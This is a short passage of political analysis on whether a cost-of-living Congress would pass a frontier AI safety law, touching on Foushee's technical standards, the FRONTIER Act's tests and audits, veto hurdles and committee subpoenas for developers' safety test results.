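Most of these promises concern jobs, children or the wealth of technology executives. Foushee's technical standards come closest to the tests and audits in the FRONTIER Act. As Schattschneider would have expected, a Congress elected on the cost of living could easily spend its time on these other conflicts and not pass a frontier safety law.

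Any such law would also need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Subpoenas are easier to issue because a committee majority can usually do it without the other chamber or the president. A committee investigating job losses could ask the same executives for their safety test results, which developers would find harder to keep private than they did under the old majority.
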